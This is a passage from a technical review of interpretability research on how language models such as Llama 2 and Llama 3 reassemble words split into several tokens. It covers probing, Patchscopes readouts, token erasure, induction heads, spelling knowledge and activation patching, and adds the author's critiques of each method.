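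Oskin's measurements avoid this difficulty because the model doesn't generate any text. People had rated 6,607 pairs of words for how related they are. Oskin used Spearman correlation to measure how well vectors from two models predict these ratings. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Word pairs | Vectors | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
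| Single-token words | Embedding table | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Multi-token words | Embedding table | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Multi-token words | Last-token state, layers 5–6 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The embeddings of a word's pieces contain almost no information about its meaning, but by layers 5 to 6 the state at its last token predicts the ratings nearly as well as a single-token word's embedding does. Single-token pairs gained at most 0.06 over the same layers, so the improvement is specific to words that needed assembling rather than a general benefit of depth. This is the best evidence of its kind I have found that the early layers recover a word's meaning as well as its identity.

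Oskin also changed the order of the pieces. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity to the original of only 0.21 when the pieces were reversed and 0.27 when they were shuffled, against a ceiling of 0.96 for single tokens. The vector is therefore more than an average of the pieces, which would be the same in any order. It is harder to tell from these figures how much more, because reversing a word also puts a different token last, and much of the early state at any position comes from the token there.

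### Where the readouts peak

The repeat prompt works best with states from layers 5 to 7, while the lens works best around layer 15. Neither figure shows when the model assembles the word. Busigin and Pinter altered Llama 2's internals and located the decisive steps in layer 1, the second layer. The lens returns the word only once the word outweighs everything else in the state, including the embedding of its last token. Patchscopes passes the inserted vector through all the model's layers again, and these layers can probably use a weaker signal.

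Other models may have differently shaped curves. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, took 3,432 English words that six models can each represent as either a single token or a pair of tokens. They ran the two pieces through each model separately, added their states, and fitted a rotation to align the sums with the states of the whole words. They then checked, on held-out words, whether each rotated sum was closest to the state of the right word. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2 it often was, even in late layers. In Falcon and Qwen 2.5 the match was good in early layers and then broke down. In Llama 3 and 3.1 it was moderate for the embeddings and disappeared almost immediately afterwards.

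When the Llama models processed the two pieces together, so that attention could connect them, they also showed a close match in their middle layers, as one would expect if Llama assembles words in context. In Gemma 2, adding two separately processed pieces already gives a fairly close match, so a successful readout there is weaker evidence of a dedicated assembly step. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves in all four models they tested, but two were Llamas and none came from the Gemma, Aya, Falcon or Qwen families.

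### How far to trust a readout

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information that the vector never held. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Faithful-Patchscopes* that these layers can also override information the vector did hold. They saved the hidden state of "broccoli" from a text that described it as purple and inserted it into a question about whether the colour was green or purple. The model answered green. Across four models, faithfulness was on average 18.84% lower where the model already strongly favoured one answer. In word readouts, a vague vector may come out as a familiar word, which could inflate the 64% somewhat, though this bias alone would rarely produce the right word out of thousands.

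Evidence on whether Patchscopes gives repeatable results is mixed. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores based on it hardly depended on the wording of the second prompt, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between versions. But in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), the average score on a set of tasks with Llama 3 was 0.38 when the researchers ran the code in parallel on several processors and 0.49 when they ran it in sequence. Neither paper tested word repetition, but a 0.11 difference caused by how the code was run is a reason not to read much into small differences between layers.

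Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words they never recovered may be missing from the inner lexicon, but their method might also have missed them. Results from Gong, Huang and Wang's Concept Lens, which proposes candidate phrases and then scores each against the hidden state, show how large that effect can be. On 2,400 prompts that hint at a phrase without naming it, the full method placed the right phrase in its top ten for 23 to 62% of prompts, depending on the model and the underlying lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates, this rose to 80 to 99%. Most of the failures had therefore come from the search for candidates, in cases where the hidden states did contain the answer.

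The repeat prompt has more chances to fail on a word with more tokens, because the model must copy every token correctly. If a model copied each token correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would complete a two-token word 81% of the time and a ten-token word only 35% of the time, even if it knew both words equally well.

### New vocabulary entries as a test

If these vectors represent words, they should work in place of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by adding single-token entries to Llama 2's vocabulary for words that its tokenizer splits, without changing the model's existing weights.

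For each word, they found the earliest layer from which Patchscopes could recover it and saved the hidden state at that layer. Words that Patchscopes could not recover from any layer were not added to the vocabulary. A new token needs two vectors, an embedding for reading it and an output row for predicting it, and the saved state does not quite match the form of either. So for each layer they fitted two rotations on the existing vocabulary, one mapping each ordinary token's state at that layer to its known embedding and the other mapping it to its known output row. They applied these rotations to the saved states, then trained two correction matrices on 20 million tokens of text, although a footnote gives 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens, which would be about 5 million.

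All the new words share the same rotations and corrections, so training could not store facts about any single word. Whatever distinguishes one word's entry from another's therefore came from the hidden states. For comparison, the team built entries by averaging the vectors of each word's pieces and put these through the same training.

The table gives the percentage of next tokens that the model predicted correctly. For new words, either the new token or the first token of the old split counts as correct.

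| Text | Words accepted | New words: original / averaged / from states | All tokens: original / averaged / from states |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 10,100 of 14,100 | 32.2 / 17.8 / 28.4 | 52.2 / 47.3 / 51.9 |
| PubMed abstracts | 5,400 of 9,500 | 28.0 / 17.1 / 25.9 | 51.7 / 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 700 of 4,400 | 41.3 / 11.9 / 41.4 | 53.5 / 21.1 / 53.2 |

Accuracy on all tokens fell by at most 0.6 points with entries built from hidden states, so the model could evidently read the new tokens and continue from them. Averaged entries lowered it by about 4 to 5 points in English and 32 in Arabic. The model was less successful at predicting the new tokens. On English Wikipedia it chose the correct new token only 17.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% with averaged entries. The original model scored 32.2%, but its task was easier because it had to guess only the first piece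 of each word.

In Arabic, the model chose the correct new token 40.2% of the time, almost as often as the original model chose the correct first piece. But this rate covers only words that occurred at least 50 times in the test text, and Patchscopes had already rejected 84% of the candidates. So the method works well for a small group of common Arabic words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that many of the rejected words are not in Llama 2's inner lexicon. Some may also have been rejected because they were split into many tokens.

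Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, extended the method to 14 languages, mainly with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They were interested in the extra tokens that bad tokenization produces. For example, text in Odia, an Indian language with its own script, takes about ten times as many tokens as the same text in English, despite having a similar number of characters. They compared several kinds of starting embedding for the same added words, then trained the embeddings further on text in each language. On topic classification and reading comprehension tests, starting from hidden states beat the alternatives by about 20 points for several languages in non-Latin scripts. For languages in the Latin alphabet, averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces did best. Starting from hidden states worked poorly for languages that the model does not officially support, such as Amharic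 and Māori.

The failure in unsupported languages fits the idea of an inner lexicon, which a model could fill only with words it has seen often enough. The success of averaging is harder to explain, since Kaplan and colleagues found averaging clearly worse in English. The extra training may explain the difference. Mehta and colleagues trained the embeddings themselves, so training could correct a bad starting embedding word by word, while the earlier experiment allowed only shared corrections. Such a correction would be easiest where the pieces are long and already carry some meaning. In Odia, a piece may be a fraction of a character, so an average contains little useful information.

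Mehta and colleagues also decoded positions inside words. "Layla" enters the model as `L`, `ay` and `la`. Patchscopes recovered "Lay" at `ay` in the first layer and the full name at `la` in the fifth. They call this subword detokenization and conclude that models build words by merging progressively larger pieces. The order of recovery is consistent with this, but the model has received only "Lay" by the time it reaches `ay`, so any assembly there would produce it. The readout also doesn't show that the model uses "Lay" to build "Layla", since `la` can attend to `L` and `ay` directly. The fragments are useful either way, because adding them to the vocabulary along with whole words, a method the team calls FragMend, gave two to three times as many new entries from 1,000 training sequences.

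In the same experiments, larger models generally yielded more recoverable words across four sizes of Qwen3.5, but the 4-billion-parameter model was an exception. Mehta and colleagues suspect that it tended to start writing out its reasoning when it should have repeated the word, which would be another way for the method to fail.

### Available and used

A new vocabulary entry shows that the model can use the vector as an input. It does not show whether later layers use the vector in an ordinary run, when the word's original tokens are still available at earlier positions. Busigin and Pinter therefore describe most earlier evidence on detokenization as correlational.

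Gong, Huang and Wang took a step towards testing whether models use the whole-word representations in their hidden states. They derived a vector for a concept by naming it in a prompt, following it with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and averaging the states over selected positions in that sentence. To check that such vectors identify words, they split 500 single-token words in two, as in `air` and `port`, and matched each derived vector against reference directions for all 500. They found the right word 98.0 to 99.8% of the time in five models, against at most 66.8% using the pieces' own directions. When they replaced one concept's vector with another's while a model was answering a question, the answers shifted towards those that fitted the replacement. This shows that models use vectors of this kind, but the vectors came from positions after the word, in an unrelated sentence.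 The experiment doesn't show whether models use the state at the word's last token in the same way.

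## What the last token forgets, and what survives of spelling

Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the tokens of a name or a split word in the state at its last token, which may come to represent the whole name or word. The accuracy of the probes dropped sharply at these positions in the early layers. The researchers had thought that the state at `_Wars`, for example, might contain some encoding of `_Star`.

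### Probes for neighbouring tokens

Feucht and colleagues trained five linear probes for every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, one each for the current token, the next token, and the tokens one, two and three places back. Each probe took the state at one position and chose among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The training data were 428,000 tokens of ordinary text from the Pile.

For testing they used CounterFact, a collection of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept only those that the model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3, so the model knows something about every name in the test. At the last token of these names, the probes for the current token and the earlier ones lost accuracy steeply. At the other tokens in the same statements they did not. Names that consist of a single token make a useful comparison, because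 there the preceding token is not part of the name. It remained recoverable nearly 100% of the time in Llama 2. (The paper is inconsistent about the first and middle tokens of a name, describing the drop there once as weaker and once as absent.)

The pattern was the same at the ends of about 80,600 split words from Wikipedia. The sample is rough because the researchers divided the text at spaces, so a word followed by a comma would count as a split word ending in a comma. That would help explain why only about 256,000 tokens of text contained so many split words.

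Feucht and colleagues call the effect token erasure. The probes also lose accuracy with depth on ordinary text, but gradually. They suggest that the loss is sudden at the ends of words and names because the model is assembling the tokens into a unit, overwriting `_Star` and `_Wars`, for example, as it builds a representation of *Star Wars*.

### A score for erasure

If assembly leaves a footprint, one could use it to list the words and phrases that a model treats as units. Feucht and colleagues tried this. Let δ(t, i) be the fall, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that the probe at position t assigns to the correct token at position t + i. A sequence of n tokens that runs from position p to position q then scores

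ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ w(t, i) · δ(t, i)] ÷ (1 + 2n), summed over t from p to q and over i = −2 and −1

The weight w(t, i) is +1 if the token at t + i belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. A sequence therefore scores highly if its tokens fade from one another's states and its last token fades from its own state, while the tokens before the sequence stay readable.

Llama 2's tokenizer splits the text "go to Calgary" into `_go`, `_to`, `_Cal`, `g` and `ary`. The probabilities in this table are invented.

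| State at | Token to recover | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Fall | Weight for `_Cal`, `g`, `ary` | Weight for `g`, `ary` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `_Cal` | `_go` | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −1 | not used |
| `_Cal` | `_to` | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −1 | not used |
| `g` | `_to` | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1 | −1 |
| `g` | `_Cal` | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +1 | −1 |
| `ary` | `_Cal` | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +1 | −1 |
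| `ary` | `g` | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | +1 | +1 |
| `ary` | `ary` | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | +1 | +1 |

The weighted falls for the whole name add up to 2.10, and dividing by 7 gives a score of 0.30. For the fragment `g`, `ary`, they add up to 0.60 because the loss of `_Cal` counts against it, and dividing by 5 gives 0.12. Extending the name backwards to include `_to` also lowers the score to about 0.27, even if the two extra terms are zero.

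To segment a document, the algorithm scores every token sequence in it and sorts them by score. It accepts the highest, then repeatedly accepts the next highest that does not overlap any already accepted, until the segments cover the text. Here it would accept "Calgary" first, which rules out the fragment. To get a vocabulary for the model, Feucht and colleagues segmented 500 documents and kept every multi-token segment that occurred more than once.

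The yield was poor. From 500 Wikipedia articles, they recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were split words or names. That figure is the sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for names, so it is too high if a name like "Kuwait" counts as both. These sequences included less than 2% of the split words in the articles. For Llama 3, they recovered about 900 sequences, of which only about 5% were split words or names.

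Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, has longer units, such as "gold medalists". Some of its sequences do look like that. But in an article about a Paralympic swimmer, Llama 3's highest-scoring segment was "After the Games she commented", along with the full stop before it and the quotation mark after it, which is hard to see as a unit of meaning. There is no independent list of a model's units, so we can't tell how many of the odd sequences are mistakes of the method.

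A high score may also reflect something other than erasure. For any sequence of two or more tokens, exactly three terms of the formula concern tokens before the sequence. A three-token sequence has only four other terms, so erasure inside it can't by itself produce a score above 4/7, or 0.57. Yet "lower case", the top sequence for Llama 2 on text from the Pile, has three tokens and scores 0.74. If the researchers applied the formula as published, part of that score must come from tokens before the sequence becoming easier to recover between layers 1 and 9, which counts as much as erasure in the formula.

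### Does the information disappear?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost surely leave a decoder transformer in different states at the last position, so in the strict sense the last state loses no information about the text. The distance between the two states is a real-analytic function of the weights, a kind of smooth function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For any two different texts, one can construct weights that give different states, which rules out the first case. Random initialisation therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and the paper also proves that gradient descent does not lead into it. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers found no two texts with the same state.

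This does not show that the tokens remain in a form later layers can use, which is what matters for detokenization. A difference can exist and still be too small, or too entangled with everything else, for those layers to use. The team's algorithm for recovering a text also needs the states at all its positions, not only the last.

Feucht and colleagues checked whether the effect arose because the probes' training data contained too few names. Most of the test sequences, whether names or not, never occurred in that data, and the effect remained after the team removed the few non-names that occurred often. This makes unfamiliar names an unlikely cause. But a probe applies the same linear rule at every position, so it can fail even when the information is still there if the model stores the tokens of a finished word in a different subspace (a different set of directions within the state).

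One could test this by training new probes only on the last tokens of split words and testing them on held-out words. If these probes succeeded where the general ones fail, the information would have moved. If they also failed, the information would at least no longer be linearly readable. Feucht and colleagues did not run this comparison.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, took the state at the last token of a name and inserted it into an otherwise empty input, followed by a vector trained to make the model write the name out. The best models, from the Pythia and Phi families, reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly. About 13% of the names were single tokens, which are easier, but most had two or three. As a control, they trained new vectors for random three-token strings from the same texts. Phi-2, the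 best model on names, reproduced only 9% of those strings.

The general probes could recover preceding tokens at ordinary positions but not at the ends of names. Here the model could write out names but hardly ever an arbitrary string. Both results make sense if a state normally carries rough copies of the last few tokens, and the model replaces these copies at the end of a name with something that identifies the name. The model can then produce the tokens again from what it knows about the name. This account also fits the finding that a name's frequency in the training data mattered more than its number of tokens. If so, the term "erasure" fits the copies but is misleading about the information, which the model can still recover. However, the comparison is loose because the models were different and writing three tokens without a mistake is harder than recovering them one by one.

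### Two routes for copying

A model loses little by dropping these copies, because attention can still reach the earlier tokens at their own positions. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models attend to those positions when they copy text verbatim, and that they have a second way of copying, which uses the ends of words.

Earlier research had described induction heads, attention heads that copy one token at a time. If a text contains `w`, `ax`, `wing` and later `w` again, such a head attends to the earlier `ax` and raises its probability. To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues wrote a string of random tokens followed by a name, then repeated the string. In a second version, they replaced the first half with other random tokens, so the model had nothing to copy. They took a head's output at the last token before the repeated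 name in the first version and inserted it into the second. One position later, they measured the probability of the name's second token. A head that copies only the next token should have little effect on this probability, so a rise suggests the head carries the whole name.

Single heads had tiny effects. In Llama 2 the strongest head raised the probability by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the runner-up, so the method is better at ranking heads than at measuring what they do. But the attention patterns agree with the ranking. Llama 2 receives "windowpane" as `window`, `p` and `ane`. When it is about to copy the word, the token heads attend to `window` and the word-copying heads, which the paper calls concept induction heads, attend to `ane`.

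Disabling many heads at once, by replacing their outputs with averages, gives stronger evidence. Without its top token heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without its concept heads, it became less accurate at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but could copy as well as before. It could still copy ordinary English words with either set disabled. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as a list comprehension. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient to read "canary" as "parrot".

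They also took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt for translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama 2 then wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the outputs of these heads don't depend on the spelling in any one language. The two routes are less distinct in other models. In Pythia, disabling the token heads also damaged translation. The researchers cannot explain this, though they note that Pythia was trained on far less text.

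In a follow-up, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the same heads to examine the state at a word's last token. The product of a head's O and V matrices determines what the head copies. Adding up these products for 80 concept heads gives a matrix called the concept lens, and doing the same for 80 token heads gives the token lens. The researchers tested both lenses on analogies in Llama 2, for instance by checking whether Athens − Greece + China lands closest to Beijing. On analogies of this kind, the concept lens raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. The token lens did best on analogies where the spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

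So one state can hold a word's meaning and its written form in different directions, and a general probe might then miss something. But the follow-up did not separate split words from single tokens, so it does not show whether the state at `ary` still encodes `_Cal` and `g`.

### How a model comes to know letters

Keeping every token would not by itself give a model the letters, because nothing in the input links `_Cal` to C, a and l. Yet models learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small character-level model to spell tokens from their embeddings alone. With embeddings from GPT-2 and RoBERTa, it could spell up to a third of the vocabulary.

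Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter. They kept all forms of a word in the same part of the data, so that a probe trained on "walked" would not be tested on "walking". For GPT-J, their best model, the probes reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 93.7, compared with 48.4 for probes on random vectors.

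Some of this knowledge probably comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do, so a vector that marks a token as an adverb also carries information about its letters. Kaushal and Mahowald found that probes given only grammatical features beat the random control but could not account for all of the knowledge. Inconsistent tokenization is another likely source. If the same string sometimes enters whole and sometimes in pieces, a model can learn that the whole and the pieces belong together. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, altered the text given to models in controlled ways and found some sources that depend on the tokenizer, such as its merge rules, and others that do not, such as meaning and syntax.

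A model can know which letters a token contains without knowing their order. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes to predict the first, second and later letters of single-token words from their embeddings. For three of four models, accuracy was above 80% on the first letter, and it fell with each further letter. But when given a few examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of the words correctly. The later letters must therefore become available somewhere above the embedding, or be present in the embedding in a form the probes could not decode.

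They then ran probes on the position just before each letter of the written-out spelling. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers, dipped, and then rose abruptly, about 45% of the way through Llama 3. In three of the four models, the rise came at the layer that attends most to the word being spelled. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that models reconstruct spelling in the middle and upper layers. But the probe reads the position from which the model is about to write the letter, so in the late layers it would succeed on any letter the model was going to write, wherever the knowledge came from. The rise is therefore better evidence of when the letter becomes available at that position than of where the model stores spelling.

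### What a question adds

In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what models store about a word from how they respond to a question about it, using 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one condition, they probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that contains no question about it, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." In the other, they asked for a property such as the last letter and probed the position where the answer should come. They counted only accuracy above what crude facts about the word, such as its length, would allow.

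The word's tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letter in every model, and 73% of the information about the last letter was already in the embedding. The amount did not reliably increase with model size. A second signal did increase with size. It appeared at the answer position in the later half of the network and depended mostly on the model being asked for that property. The answer position held less information about the last letter than the word's tokens did in Qwen3-0.6B, but more in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. The probes could read word length at the answer position, but from the word's tokens they did no better than the crude baseline.

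Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate words split into several tokens from single-token words. Doing so would also test erasure, since the last letter of a split word is the last letter of its last token. If the model erases information about that token, the last-letter signal should fade over the early layers in split words but persist in single-token words.

Counting how often a letter occurs in a word requires all of the word's tokens, so it tests more directly what the last token retains. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), models of 2 to 9 billion parameters had to say how many times a letter occurs in a word, from one to three, without writing anything else first. They did little better than guessing. Yet linear probes on the word's last token recovered the count more than 80% of the time for most layers. The probes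 were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

This may mean that the last token retains some information about letters in the earlier ones, which the model then fails to use. But the probe might instead be detecting word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter. Datta and colleagues used no control task. In the first version of Acharya and colleagues' counting task, length alone predicted 43.9% of the answers, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer. After they removed this and other shortcuts, probes at the answer position still beat the baseline in 14 of 16 models, so at least some of the letter-count information is real.

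Datta and colleagues go further and argue that the last layers actively suppress the right count. Their main evidence is a logit-lens analysis in which the wrong answer gains probability near the output. They ran it only on questions the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must be the most likely one by the last layer, so a late gain is weak evidence of a dedicated mechanism. Using activation patching, they also found one head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B that consistently made the right answer less likely, which gives their claim some independent support.

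*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) tried supplying the missing information by adding each token's letters and their positions to its embedding before training. In a model with 816 million parameters, accuracy improved by 14.8% on counting letters and by 5.9% on naming the letter at a given position. The models still spelled words forwards when asked to spell them backwards.

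## Changing the model's internals to find the mechanism

Readouts don't show which components build a whole-word representation or whether later layers use it. The simplest test is to remove a component's output (ablation) and measure what changes.

### Removing the updates that carry the word

Kaplan and colleagues tested their proposal that the MLPs supply the word by applying the logit lens to each MLP's update, the vector it adds to the residual stream. In their experiment with typos, an update at the last token matched the intended word in at least one layer for 70% of words, usually a few layers before the hidden state did.

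They then tested whether the word depends on these updates. They took single-token words ending in "-ing", "-ion" or "-est" and split off the suffix, so "eating" became `eat` and `ing`. They used the lens to find the MLP updates at the suffix that decoded as the whole word. These occurred in about 5% of layers, or one or two of the 32 in Llama 2. When they set these updates to zero, the lens could recover only 18% of the words from the hidden state, down from 85%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen updates had almost no effect.

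The method accounts for part of this drop. Kaplan and colleagues selected updates that point towards the word's embedding, removed them, and measured whether the hidden state still pointed towards it. The hidden state is a sum that includes these updates, so removing them moves it away from the word's embedding whether or not later layers use them.

Their second experiment avoids the problem because it measures the model's answers. With the prompt "The capital of [country] is", Llama 2 was right 95% of the time when the country's name was a single token and 88% when they split the name in two. Removing the updates that decoded as the country's name reduced accuracy on the split names to 41%, while removing random updates reduced it to 74%. Random updates from the same layers would have been a fairer control, because random updates can come from any depth, while the ones that carry the name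 may come from layers that do other important work on it. Setting an update to zero also deletes everything else in it, possibly including facts about the country. Still, an extra loss of 33 points from removing one or two vectors is good evidence that the model uses them.

Kaplan and colleagues observed the model's attention but did not intervene on it. In 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia, attention from the second token to the first was high in the first few layers and then fell by up to 90%. Split words showed more attention than single-token words in layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero), but less in layer 0 and in every layer from 3 to 17. This timing suggests that the model collects a word's earlier tokens in layers 1 and 2, but only an intervention could confirm it.

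### A score for recovered words

Busigin and Pinter wanted to identify the components more exactly, and for this they needed a score for how well a model recovers a split word. They used English words that are single tokens and split them artificially, so that each word could enter the model either whole or in pieces. In the main experiments, nothing preceded the word except a start-of-text marker. Their score, canonicity, compares the final positions of the two runs:

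canonicity = cosine similarity of (state at the last token of the split word, state at the single token)

Busigin and Pinter took both states after layer 30 of Llama 2's 32 layers, numbered from zero, so only one layer remained. At this depth, the similarity also tracks the model's predictions well. They ranked all two-token splits by canonicity and divided them into fifths. The model's first choice for the next token was the same as after the intact word 78% of the time in the top fifth, where canonicity averaged 0.97, and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth, where it averaged 0.65.

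Some of the failures are surprising:

| Word | Successful split | Failed split | Top predictions after the failed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| shown | `_sh`, `own` (0.96) | `_show`, `n` (0.29) | ights, roll, eth |
| median | `_med`, `ian` (0.92) | `_media`, `n` (0.26) | ation, in, ama |
| gender | `_g`, `ender` (0.98) | `_ge`, `nder` (0.36) | 8, k, - |
| cried | `_c`, `ried` (0.92) | `_cr`, `ied` (0.29) | ie, it, e |

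When "shown" is split into "show" and "n", the model treats the "n" as the start of a new word, such as "nights" or "nation", even though a reader would sensibly divide the word this way. In all four examples, the successful split has the longer last token. These words have some of the largest differences between their best and worst splits, so they may not be typical.

Canonicity compares the model only with itself, so a model that represented a split word in a different form would get a low score even if later layers could use that form equally well. The close relationship between canonicity and predictions suggests that this is uncommon, but Busigin and Pinter acknowledge the possibility.

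### Patching one word into another

The main method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves an internal vector, then runs it on a second input, replaces the corresponding vector with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying from a run that succeeds into one that fails tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

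Busigin and Pinter patched between pairs of split words, one successful and one failed, that have one token in common:

| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | `_po`, `or` (0.91) | `_err`, `or` (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | `_fo`, `lder` (0.94) | `_fo`, `od` (0.51) | 6,254 |

When two words share their last token, both runs start with the same vector at that position, so any later difference there must come from the first token, through attention. When two words share their first token, attention can copy the same information from it in both runs, so the difference between success and failure must come from the last token.

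Suppose one patches a vector from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". The outcome of interest is how closely the patched run's state at layer 30 resembles the state for the intact word "poor". On average, this similarity is about 0.43 without a patch and 0.95 in the successful run, so

gap closed = (similarity after patching − 0.43) ÷ (0.95 − 0.43)

A patch that raised the similarity to 0.69 would close half the gap. The failed splits also do badly compared with the lower baseline. The state for `_err`, `or` has a similarity of 0.48 to the state for "error", barely more than a failed split typically has to its partner's word.

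### What attention carries

For pairs that share a last token, patching the output of layer 1's attention closes 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. Patching components in layer 0 has no effect. Busigin and Pinter explain that the last position has not yet received anything from the first token. The architecture would allow layer 0's attention to move that information, so its failure to do so is a finding about Llama 2. This agrees with Kaplan and colleagues, who measured no extra attention within split words in layer 0.

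The patch also changes the model's predictions. With the patch, the model's top prediction matched its top prediction after the intact word, such as "poor", 27.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% without the patch. The match rate for successful splits was 60.4%, so the patch closed 42% of the gap between unpatched and successful splits. Patching in an attention output from an unrelated word closed 1%.

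Most of the effect comes from three of the layer's heads. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%, but patching all three closes 39%, more than the sum of the two. The effect depends on the information these heads copy from the first token. Patching where they attend made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the sequence has only three tokens, including the start marker, and so gives a head few places to attend. In a long text, a head also has to attend to the right token, and this experiment doesn't test how it does so.

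The outputs of the three heads have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 above or below zero. The heads therefore push the state slightly but consistently towards the word, without fully forming it. The size of the push has a rank correlation of 0.52 with the success of the split.

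Busigin and Pinter also tested whether early attention has the same effect in any text. They paired 1,000 two-word sequences that share a second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", and patched the same attention output. Canonicity isn't defined for two words, so they measured similarity to the source run's final state instead. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

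The effect is much larger for split words than for ordinary neighbouring words, but the comparison favours the split words. Busigin and Pinter selected the split-word pairs for a large difference between success and failure, which they could not do for two-word sequences. Comparing split words with phrases such as "social security" would be more informative, because it would show whether layer 1 attention matters as much for compounds.

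### What the MLP adds

When two words share their first token, layer 1's attention output is nearly the same in both runs. The average cosine similarity is 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words with different first tokens, and patching this output closes only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of layer 1's MLP closes 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the first token, and the MLP then combines it with the last.

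The evidence that attention transmits information between tokens is stronger than the evidence that the MLP combines it. The MLP's output in the run on `_fo`, `lder` reflects the token `lder` as well as any combination of the two tokens. Patching it into the run on `_fo`, `od` might therefore help mainly by supplying information about `lder`, which later layers could combine with `_fo`. Pairs that share a last token help estimate this effect, because their MLP outputs can differ only through the first token. In those pairs, no single MLP closed more than 28% of the gap, so composition in layer 1 probably accounts for only part of the 53%. If patching in the MLP output from another word that ends in `lder` brought the model nearly as close to "folder", that would show that the output mostly describes the last token.

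When Busigin and Pinter remove the layer 1 MLP's output at the last token, canonicity falls from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any MLP. Removing the layer 0 MLP's output causes a similar drop, even though the patching results suggest that the first token has not yet influenced the last token's position at that layer. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from disrupting the processing of single tokens. Beyond layer 3, removing any one MLP leaves canonicity above 0.93.

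### Lookup or composition?

Kaplan and colleagues propose that the MLPs retrieve a stored word from the inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue that layer 1's MLP instead applies a continuous transformation. When they multiplied its output at the last token by a factor α between 0 and 4, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. They argue that this smooth curve rules out a discrete lookup, which would have produced a threshold or a step.

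I don't think this follows. The state after scaling is

r + α · m

where m is the MLP's output and r is everything else in the residual stream. The MLP has already computed m before the scaling, so m is the same vector at every value of α, whether the MLP retrieved it or composed it. As α changes, the state moves along a straight line, and the later layers are continuous functions of the state. Canonicity therefore has to change continuously. For example, suppose that m is an exact entry from a table and that r is equally long and at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the state and m is then α ÷ √(1 + α²), which is 0, 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89 for α = 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. A sharp step in the measured curve would have revealed something about the later layers, but its absence says nothing about how the MLP produced m. A better test would change the MLP's input gradually from one word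 to another and measure whether the output changes gradually or jumps.

The two accounts are also closer than they appear. Leaving out details that differ between models, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σ f(kᵢ · x) · vᵢ, summed over its neurons

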